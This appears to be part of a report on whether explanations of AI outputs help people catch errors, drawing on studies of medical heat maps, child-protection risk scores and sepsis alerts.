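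The map also doesn't show what the model found in the red areas. Because the channels have been added together, the same red patch could come from fluid, an old scar or a feeding tube. The colours don't show how strong the evidence was either, since software usually rescales each map to its own range. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in networks like theirs, the values in the full map, including the negative ones, add up to the model's score, apart from a constant and a change of scale. The map shows how the score is distributed across the image, so it can't independently confirm the score.

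### Testing the maps

A heat map could look sensible without depending on what the model has learned, for example by tracing the edges in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained model's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and checking whether the maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the model learned. The team also compared the trained model's maps with those from a model trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed.

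Those failures now look less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer.

Ordinary Grad-CAM passes the scrambling test too. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised their network's final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to 0.03. This shows only that the map depends on the model, and a reviewer also needs to know whether it helps to expose wrong outputs. To find out, the team trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false, depending on the network and the site.

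At Stanford, the hottest point on the better network's map was inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings. Other radiologists, asked to mark one point, hit the outlined area 88.8% of the time. The researchers also measured how much of each map's heat was concentrated on the chest. By that measure, wrong flags usually looked as plausible as correct ones. This makes sense because a confident false alarm comes from something that resembles disease, normally inside the chest.

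The model's confidence was a better guide than its heat maps to which flags were false. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence cut this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with heat most concentrated on the chest cut it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heat slightly raised the share of false flags. Heat on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice that a map highlights a rib. No radiologists took part in this test, but other studies have tested how clinicians use such maps.

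### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps would protect clinicians from a model with a known fault. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each was as a cause.

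Two of the nine vignettes had no AI predictions, to set a baseline. Six had predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, and the last had advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density.

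| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model and heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model and heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, mostly because they diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have. The heat maps recovered about two of those points, but that could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The maps may help, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

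Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the maps obviously wrong, highlighting only irrelevant areas, and had expected clinicians to notice. Clinicians may have missed the problem partly because they weren't looking for this kind of fault. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

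Clinicians who saw colour on the bones in the heat map also had to guess that the model was responding to bone density, connect that with age, and conclude that it was using age as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. With a sentence such as "this model rates pneumonia as likely in anyone over 80", they would not have needed to work this out. The researchers suggested that text might work better than images and that clinicians might need more training with the maps, Healthcare Dive reports.

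A clinician who distrusted the map would still have had to make the diagnosis. An 85-year-old can have pneumonia regardless of what the model based its prediction on. The cases were also hard, and unaided clinicians judged them correctly only 73% of the time. Some who were unsure probably followed the model's prediction.

### Boxes and typical examples

A randomised experiment in 2022 compared local with global explanations among 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about two of them. The local explanation was a box around the suspicious area. The global explanation was a typical example of the diagnosis, shown beside the X-ray, and a statement that the system worked by comparing images with such examples. Radiologists prepared both kinds by hand, so the pictures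 were probably better than software would produce.

When the AI's advice was right, physicians shown boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown typical examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians shown boxes also agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have treated the box as a reason to accept the advice and move on.

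The advice was right three times in four, so these rates give an overall accuracy of about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical examples. Physicians shown boxes therefore did about as well as if they had accepted all the advice. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

### Factory inspectors and radiologists

The best results for heat maps come from two randomised experiments by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Every worker saw a photograph of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. One group also saw a heat map of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In the second experiment,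 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. All the radiologists saw a similar score, and some also saw a heat map.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound items passed and the share of faulty ones caught. With heat maps, it rose from 88.6% to 96.3% for the inspectors and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists. The maps didn't slow either group down. With maps, both groups also did slightly better on average than the AI alone, which scored 95.6% on the inspectors' task and 82.2% on the radiologists'.

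The two gains came about differently, as the acceptance rates show.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs corrected | Gap in acceptance, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 79.9 points |
| Inspectors, score and heat map | 98.6% | 96.9% | 95.5 points |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 50.8% | 32.9 points |

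With heat maps, the inspectors got better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, while the radiologists mostly accepted more of the AI's outputs. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without maps, so their whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms. This still helped, because without maps they had been rejecting more than a quarter of the AI's right outputs. A map that makes people accept more outputs will improve the decisions of a group that starts out too sceptical, but worsen those of a group that already accepts too much.

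The figures for wrong outputs need some caution because the AI's published accuracy implies that it got only five images wrong in each experiment. A very clear or very confusing map on one of those images would have changed the result a lot. The inspectors' improvement is large, but it comes from one factory.

### Other trials with clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Two-thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong AI outputs, and only two of those found that they did.

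The larger and more careful studies in the review had less encouraging results for heat maps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided and 87.7% with AI. Accuracy rose to 88.5% when heat maps were added, a difference that could be due to chance, and when the maps led surgeons to change their answers, the change was a mistake 31% of the time. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM maps during routine work on Covid-19 chest X-rays and didn't change their diagnoses. The review also cites an experiment with 92 radiologists, in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added.

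Results for skin cancer are more hopeful. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested explanations that mark areas of a skin lesion and name the features dermatologists look for there. These explanations raised clinicians' confidence and trust but not their accuracy, compared with AI alone. A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the 76 dermatologists tested, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

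Some other good results are hard to rely on. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%. But only three radiologists took part, and each read the same scans first without maps and then with them, so practice and memory may explain some of the gain. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* tested a model that draws boxes around the patches of the retina that contributed most to its output. These boxes are a more faithful explanation than Grad-CAM maps, but three of the six ophthalmologists who tested the model co-wrote the paper.

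Across medicine more widely, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

### When a picture helps

The Siemens inspectors could look at the spot a heat map marked and see whether it was a speck of dust or, by comparing it with a photograph of a faultless board, a missing component. This took little expertise, and when Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with members of the public, heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had no such reference. They couldn't establish whether pneumonia or heart failure had caused a cloudy patch just by looking at it more closely, because the diagnosis also depends on the patient's history and blood tests.

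Radiologists are better equipped to check a heat map, but the map must be precise enough to check. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that the highlights for a muscle disease were too broad and often in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust.

Even a precise heat map explains only part of some decisions. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied radiologists using AI to work out how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation helped them verify individual lesions and catch mistakes at that level, but did not let them check how the system had used those lesions to assign a stage.

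Ud Din and colleagues think explanations based on examples are more promising, because they make clinicians compare alternatives. In one small study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when 16 clinicians saw similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. The largest study in this group had 118 participants, but they weren't experts, and its main results were about understanding, trust and satisfaction. Examples don't always help. In the 2022 experiment, when the AI was right, physicians who saw typical X-rays did worse than those who saw boxes. Showing evidence against the AI's answer seems the better idea to test next, since a Grad-CAM map omits it.

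## Child protection hotlines: tools for examining a risk score

Staff at one child protection hotline often did not follow wrong risk scores, even though the software gave no reasons for its scores. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had their own evidence to compare with the score. Researchers have since designed tools that let such staff examine a score directly, but nobody has yet shown that these tools lead to better decisions.

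### The screener and the score

When a teacher or relative calls the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener records the allegation, looks up the family in public records and recommends whether to send the report for investigation ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"). A supervisor makes the final decision. Screening out the wrong report can leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation can distress a family for years.

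Since August 2016, screeners have also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool covers reports that state law allows the county to dismiss and estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. It uses hundreds of items about the people named in the report, including benefits, criminal records, behavioural health and earlier contact with child welfare.

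The software converts each child's estimated probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score in the family. The first version also had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again, and displayed whichever model's score was higher.

This scale is easy to misread. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that in a Colorado county with a similar tool, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal from home and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The risk therefore more than triples over the last five steps, and even a child with the top score is slightly more likely to stay at home than to be removed.

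A removal score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory screen-in" label, though a supervisor can still approve an override and screen the report out. Staff see the score or the label without the reasons for it.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

After the launch, a technical fault made some database queries return zero instead of a family's history. Screeners therefore saw wrong scores on some reports, although most scores were correct or close. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones. The fault gave them a rare chance to study this, because deliberately showing staff wrong scores for real families would have been unethical.

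Staff paid attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of cases both before and after its launch, but their selection changed. After launch, they screened in 71% of the cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, up from 58%.

They didn't follow it blindly, though. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underscored children whom staff had screened in, and for only 15% of the others, so the extra concern seems justified.

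Staff were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those given the label in error. Below the top band of scores, they treated overscored cases much like correctly scored ones.

In this study, a "correct" score is the one the model would have produced from the right inputs. The study therefore shows that staff could compensate for faulty data, which is easier than knowing when the model is wrong about a child. If the software had lost a family's history, the screener could still read it in the county's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was important, as was many staff members' experience of screening without a score.

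They are unsure whether listing reasons for the score would have helped. A line reading "earlier reports: 0" might have exposed the fault immediately. But staff might have trusted the list, stopped opening the records, and missed more of the errors.

Departing from the score also affected racial disparities. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated as high-risk. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with better data from the county.

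| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The tool alone would have produced a much wider gap. Staff prevented that, but the gap was about the same as before they had the tool. It is unclear whether staff decisions were also more accurate than the tool's. The first analysis found the tool 4.5 points more accurate than staff, but the second found it 2 points less accurate, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion either way.

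### The theories staff built for themselves

About five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched staff at the hotline and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Staff remembered brief training, years earlier, on how to run the tool and view the score. Few recalled being told which inputs it used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the interviewer how the tool worked.

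The county had published documentation about the model online, but the people who designed and ran the tool deliberately told screeners little about it because they feared that screeners would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

So staff experimented with the tool. They guessed scores before running it, which one screener described as a "gamble on what this score's gonna be", and discussed surprising results across their desks. Some ran the tool twice, once with a relative left out, to see how much that person's records affected the score. They became fairly good at predicting scores, but still saw some they couldn't explain.

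Many screeners thought that repeated reports raise the score, whatever the reason for them. They described "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other during a dispute. In another case, staff attributed a high score to the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They had no other evidence of immediate danger, so they overrode the score.

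The theory about repeated reports is at least partly right, since earlier reports are among the inputs. But screeners can use it to dismiss almost any high score. Suppose a family has five retaliatory reports and an older child in foster care. A screener who attributes the score to the reports may never ask how much the foster placement contributed, and the tool's screen doesn't show this. An accurate list of the factors behind the score would let the screener check.

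Better explanations of the score would not have settled every disagreement, because screeners were mostly assessing whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. In a companion study, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues' *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), staff told the same researchers that they also felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often.

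### Sibyl: five views of a score

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county to design Sibyl, a tool for explaining a model's risk scores. Teams there spend five to ten minutes on a report, much of it weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors". When the researchers gave them a score from 1 to 20 in a practice session, teams tended to disregard it if it conflicted with their own view. One team said they wished they knew how the model had reached the score.

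The researchers designed five views, and 13 screeners later tested four of them. The researchers asked each screener to review seven cases, which combined real call descriptions, with the names changed, and computer-generated family data. The last column gives the share of the 73 completed reviews in which screeners called each view helpful.

| View | What it displays | What a screener can find out | Helpful |
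|---|---|---|---|
| Factor list | How much each factor raised or lowered this score | Which facts the score rests on | 91.8% |
| Sandbox | The new score after changing up to four inputs | Whether a doubtful fact made a difference | 16.4% |
| Similar cases | Timelines of past families with similar inputs | What happened to those families | Not tested |
| Factor importance | The factors the model relies on most overall | How the model generally works | 0% |
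| Factor distributions | Typical inputs for each score, and the share of children removed | What a score of 15 has meant in the past | 20.5% |

The factor list uses Shapley values, like many of the lists given to fraud analysts. To measure a factor's overall importance, the software shuffles that factor's values among past cases and checks how much worse the model's predictions become.

Screeners probably preferred the factor list because it matched the way they already worked. At their request, the researchers added an option to show risk and protective factors side by side. The sandbox takes time and is useful only to someone with a particular question in mind. Screeners thought the two global views contained too much information to use during a decision but could be valuable in training.

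These ratings don't show that the list improved decisions. The family data were artificial, so the researchers had no real outcomes to compare decisions with. Fraud analysts also felt more confident when they had lists of factors, even though the lists did not measurably help them.

The Colorado screeners objected to the similar-case view, and the researchers left it out of the test. The screeners' agency discourages basing decisions on past cases, because doing so can repeat old biases or become self-fulfilling. For example, if the county had often removed children from families like the one under review, the display would make removal look like the natural outcome. The software also gave every factor equal weight when it searched for similar families, so a trivial resemblance counted as much as an important one.

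Kawakami and colleagues showed staff in Allegheny County sketches of possible new displays, and the staff were divided over the idea of showing similar cases. Six of the nine people asked thought such a display would be at least somewhat useful, and some hoped it would make decisions more consistent. One supervisor objected, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case."

All eight Allegheny staff who were asked about changing the tool's inputs liked the idea, whereas the Colorado screeners rated the sandbox poorly. The screeners had tried a working version, while the Allegheny staff were judging a sketch. The Allegheny staff had also used a score at work for years and knew what they wanted to remove from it, such as the records of dead relatives or a jail term from ten years ago, so they were asking for a way to correct the score as well as understand it.

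The county's worry about manipulation applies here, since a screener could keep changing inputs until the score supported a decision they had already made. Staff suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for each change. That seems a better safeguard than not telling staff how the tool works.

Six of eight staff also liked a display that put the factors behind the score next to relevant factors the tool could not consider. This would show reviewers what information the system didn't have, which is one of their basic questions and one that an ordinary factor list doesn't answer.

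### Counterfactual explanations and their traps

In the sandbox, the screener chooses what to change. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different output, and software usually searches for it. If f(x) is the output for case x, the software looks for another case, x′, that solves:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d measures how far apart two cases are.

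A hypothetical tool gives a family 2 points for each earlier report, 3 points if any of those reports led to an investigation, and 4 points if a parent has a jail record. It flags families with 12 points or more. A family with four earlier reports, one investigation and a father with a jail record gets 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 points.

| Change | Points | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | Yes |
| One fewer report | 13 | Yes |
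| Two fewer reports | 11 | No |
| No earlier investigation | 12 | Yes |
| No jail record | 11 | No |
| No earlier reports, but the investigation stays | 7 | No |

The software could show "without the father's jail record, the tool would not have flagged this family", or it could show the same message about two of the reports. Which one it shows depends on d, the measure of how big a change is, so someone has to decide whether removing two reports is a bigger change than removing a jail record. Either message could help the screener see that the flag depends on information that may be irrelevant. The first would help if the screener knows that the father has no contact with the child, and the second if the two reports came from feuding parents.

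The last row of the table describes an impossible family, with an earlier investigation but no earlier reports that could have led to it. A real family with no earlier reports would have no earlier investigation either, and would get 4 points, not 7. Sibyl's first version had the same problem because the model stored a child's age both as a number and as a set of age groups. A user could change one without the other, and so describe a child as both nine years old and under one. To address this, the researchers combined linked inputs in the display.

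What-if displays may also encourage people to mistake a correlation for a cause, as Zytek and colleagues warn. In the example, two fewer reports would remove the flag, but the child would be no safer if a worried teacher had not made a report. The Colorado screeners had hoped to use what-if displays to find out what to change about a child's situation to reduce the risk. They couldn't, because the model had learned only which facts tend to go with removal.

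Factor lists can also be puzzling. One participant saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a score and commented, "which I can't imagine is protective". The model was a type of regression that adds up weighted inputs, which is about as simple as predictive models get, but even an interpretable model needs inputs that make sense to the people who use it.

### A field experiment in Colorado

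Grimon and Mills tested how a risk score affected real decisions in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned families to two groups, one with scores available to staff and one with scores hidden. Families that were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the same teams of about five people discussed families from both groups.

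A team member read the call aloud before anyone looked up the score. Staff could look up nearly all of the information the model used, which did not include the current allegation. They knew what the inputs were but were not told why a call received a particular score.

The training used examples to show hotline staff why they should not decide by the score alone. State law requires them to send a clear allegation of sexual abuse for investigation even if the child has no history. A family with a long history may get a high score even when the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

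Hospital records suggest that the score helped protect children. When it was available, children had 21% fewer injury-related admissions, or about three fewer per 100. A difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the score had no effect (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

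This is encouraging but not conclusive. Most injuries are unrelated to abuse, and the trial found no clear change in maltreatment confirmed by doctors, which was rare, or in later reports and removals. Two of the tool's developers also led the research programme that included the trial, although they had no access to the hospital records.

Teams with the score didn't investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring families, but they seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children these teams screened out came to somewhat less harm than those screened out without the score.

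The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. When the score was available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, with a similar increase for words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score quickly summarized the family's history, so teams could focus more on what had changed. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The researchers can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, simply reminded teams to think about the past.

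Teams also had good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. Investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score during the previous year, so another visit might have added little. A manager who measured only how often staff acted on high scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect. Acceptance rates suit a fraud flag, which is a proposed answer, but this score was only one piece of evidence for a different question, whether to investigate.

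The trial did not compare scores with and without reasons, so a factor list might have helped the teams further or hindered them. But unlike many Allegheny screeners, the teams already had a clear idea of what the score included and left out. That may have been enough for them to combine the score sensibly with information from the call.

### The tools in 2026

In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still described its tool as in use. According to its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department has also advised other jurisdictions that were considering such models. Grimon and Mills note that some states have held back from adopting them because of concerns about bias.

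The county's web page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. The department's 2024 account says more precisely that the model predicts court-ordered removal. One screener interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues had pointed out that harm and removal are different risks. A new screener who learned about the tool from the web page would misunderstand what the score means.

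## Sepsis alerts: training staff without explaining each alert

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina deliberately gave its nurses AI alerts for sepsis without explaining the reason for each one. The developers focused instead on testing the system and training its users. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. About one in five patients admitted to the hospital develop it, and about one in ten of those die during their stay, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019).

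Doctors need to treat sepsis within hours, but it is hard to recognise early. Symptoms such as fever and confusion have many other causes, there is no standard definition, and experts who review the same cases often disagree. Duke had already tried one automatic warning. Its pop-ups appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them.

### How Sepsis Watch worked

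Duke launched the new system, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department in November 2018. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020), the system used information from the patient's electronic record that stays fixed during a visit, such as age and existing illnesses, and information that changes, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and medicines given. Every hour, a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary as new data arrive, estimated the risk that the patient would meet Duke's criteria for sepsis within four hours. Separate software checked every five minutes whether the patient already met them.

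A nurse from the rapid response team, which helps deteriorating patients across the hospital, carried a tablet that showed patients as coloured cards. A black card meant the patient met the criteria, and a red card meant a risk score above 60%. On an average day there were about 14 black cards and 7 red ones, and the nurse had to phone the emergency doctor about each card. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment, the nurse moved the card to a list that tracked the tests and drugs due over the next six hours.

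Only about 20% of red cards were correct, so staff could expect one or two correct cards a day. A nurse who read a score of 60% as a 60% chance of sepsis would have expected at least three times as many. But a wrong card usually led only to a phone call and another look at the patient, which does much less harm than a wrongful fraud investigation.

### Why the developers left out the reasons

Sendak and colleagues argue that the treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever caused it. A nurse would take the same next step whether the score had risen because of a fast pulse or an abnormal blood count. This is a good argument against using the reasons for an alert to choose a treatment, but staff may also want those reasons to judge whether the alert is right.

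The developers also compare the model to a laboratory test. Doctors act on blood results without knowing exactly how the laboratory produced them, because they know how often the test misses a disease and how often it raises a false alarm. However, a blood test measures the same thing in every patient, whereas two patients can get the same risk score for different reasons. Regulators also make sure that laboratory tests are reliable, but Duke's team worked with officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch did not count as a diagnostic medical device.

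Their other reasons were more practical. They didn't think users could reliably understand how this kind of network turned inputs into a score, and clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for better predictions. Doctors might not want to spend more time studying software and less with patients. One team member also called the human body "a black box", meaning that medicine often works without a full account of causes.

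### What staff got instead

Sepsis Watch first ran silently for three months, while clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. The nurses' training covered the diagnosis and treatment of sepsis, each step of the new workflow, and who was responsible for what. They practised on a test version with artificial patient data. During the first two weeks of live use, the developers' staff gave them one-to-one training on shift.

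Nurses also had people to ask. The first user was a nurse who had helped design the system, and Duke created a full-time post to work with front-line staff. The tablet included contact details and a two-minute feedback form. Nurses' comments helped shape a second version, which appeared two months after the launch.

The team sent staff weekly figures on how many patients the system had flagged, how many moved to the treatment list, and how often those patients received antibiotics and tests within three hours. These figures mostly measured how well staff were treating sepsis. They didn't include how many cases the system missed, although clinicians discussed individual successes and failures at meetings. The team also called the system a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence" with staff, which seems a questionable omission from training about an AI system.

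The developers summarised the model on a one-page "Model Facts" label, which they based on the labels for medicines.

| Section | What it covers for the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Name, location and version | Which model this is and where it is in use |
| Summary | It estimates the chance of meeting sepsis criteria within four hours |
| Mechanism | How it calculates the score |
| Validation and performance | Test results on past patients and on a later six-month sample |
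| Uses and directions | Use it to pick out patients for further assessment, after testing it locally |
| Warnings | Do not use it in intensive care without further evaluation, after a first episode of sepsis, or as a diagnosis |
| Other information | Publications and related models |

The idea came from a different Duke model, which predicted whether patients would die in hospital. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) recall that someone asked whether the model could also decide who should go to intensive care. The question reminded the team of an earlier model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at low risk of death. Those patients had survived because hospitals sent them to intensive care, so using the score to ration that care could have killed such patients. The fact sheet for the Duke mortality model,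 described in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, therefore warned against using it to prioritise intensive care.

Some entries on the sepsis label would not help a nurse much. One is the model's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. A nurse looking at a red card needs to know that only one in five is right, which the later sample's high AUC of 0.943 does not show. Sendak and colleagues write that AUC gives clinicians no guidance on how to act on an alert.

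Another entry says that the model learned to identify first episodes of sepsis, and that its accuracy for repeated episodes needs further evaluation. That is useful to a researcher, but a nurse needs an instruction, such as:

> Do not rely on Sepsis Watch if the patient has already had sepsis during this stay. We have not tested whether it can detect a second episode, so the patient may be in danger even if the card is not red. If you are worried, assess the patient and call the doctor.

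This version names a fact the nurse can check, warns against false reassurance and says what to do instead. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use, but there is little evidence on how to write them well. The label's designers said in 2020 that it still needed rigorous testing. Participants interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted the information inside the software, along with practice sessions, and preferred familiar terms such as "false positives" to developers' jargon.

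### TREWS: an alert with starred factors

Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) did show reasons. Its screen listed the patient's measurements and starred those that mattered most to the model. To choose them, the software replaced each value with the average for all patients and recalculated the risk. For example, if a patient's risk of 0.70 falls to 0.45 with an average lactate level but only to 0.65 with an average pulse, lactate matters more. The method ranked changes by size alone, so a star could also mark a value that had lowered the risk.

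For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at one hospital. Most couldn't explain how TREWS differed from the simpler alert it had replaced. Some wrongly thought TREWS checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. Someone who believes this may dismiss an alert when no single measurement looks alarming.

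The clinicians didn't think understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore how much each factor mattered. They had learned to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and questioning its developers. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether it had been tested on patients like theirs. The 20 clinicians worked at a hospital that had readily adopted the system, and they were describing their decisions from memory. People's accounts of what helps them often don't match their performance, as the fraud experiments showed.

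Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians responded to 89% of the 31,591 TREWS alerts, 73% of them within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated. A later review of the records found that they had confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients who had sepsis, which implies about 25% for patients who did not. They were therefore fairly good at telling right alerts from wrong ones, but they had also examined the patients, so the stars may have helped little.

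When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed or didn't evaluate it. Part of this difference is expected, because a doctor who has just confirmed sepsis will normally order antibiotics. A separate analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted for the patients' condition, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert was promptly confirmed than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

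The researchers did not randomise patients, so the difference in deaths may not be due to TREWS. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients without typical symptoms, for those with severe and complex illness, and during evenings and nights. Any of these could affect survival, and adjustment can correct only for what is in the records. No group used TREWS without stars, so even if TREWS did reduce deaths, that wouldn't show that the reasons had helped.

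### Can reliability and instructions replace reasons?

The case for Duke's approach is that an alert only has to send staff to the right patient, where they decide based on the evidence in front of them. To use the alert well, they need to know how often it is right in their own hospital, which patients it doesn't work for, and what to do when it appears. Reasons for the score would take time to read and wouldn't replace an examination.

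The reply is that a nurse still has to spot the exceptional patient. Knowing that 20% of red cards are right doesn't help the nurse work out which ones, and a label can warn only about exceptions the developers thought of. For example, a seizure can raise lactate without any infection. A nurse who saw a star beside lactate could tell the doctor that the seizure might explain the alert. Without the star, the nurse could still find the lactate result in the record, but wouldn't know whether it had driven the score. Showing reasons might also have exposed the pneumonia model's mistake, since most nurses would find "asthma lowers the risk" odd.

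Some clinicians do want explanations. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, critical care nurses and doctors thought displays based on Shapley values would help them assess predictions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinicians considered explanations essential, particularly when they disagreed with the AI. This is the same sort of evidence as the TREWS interviews, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

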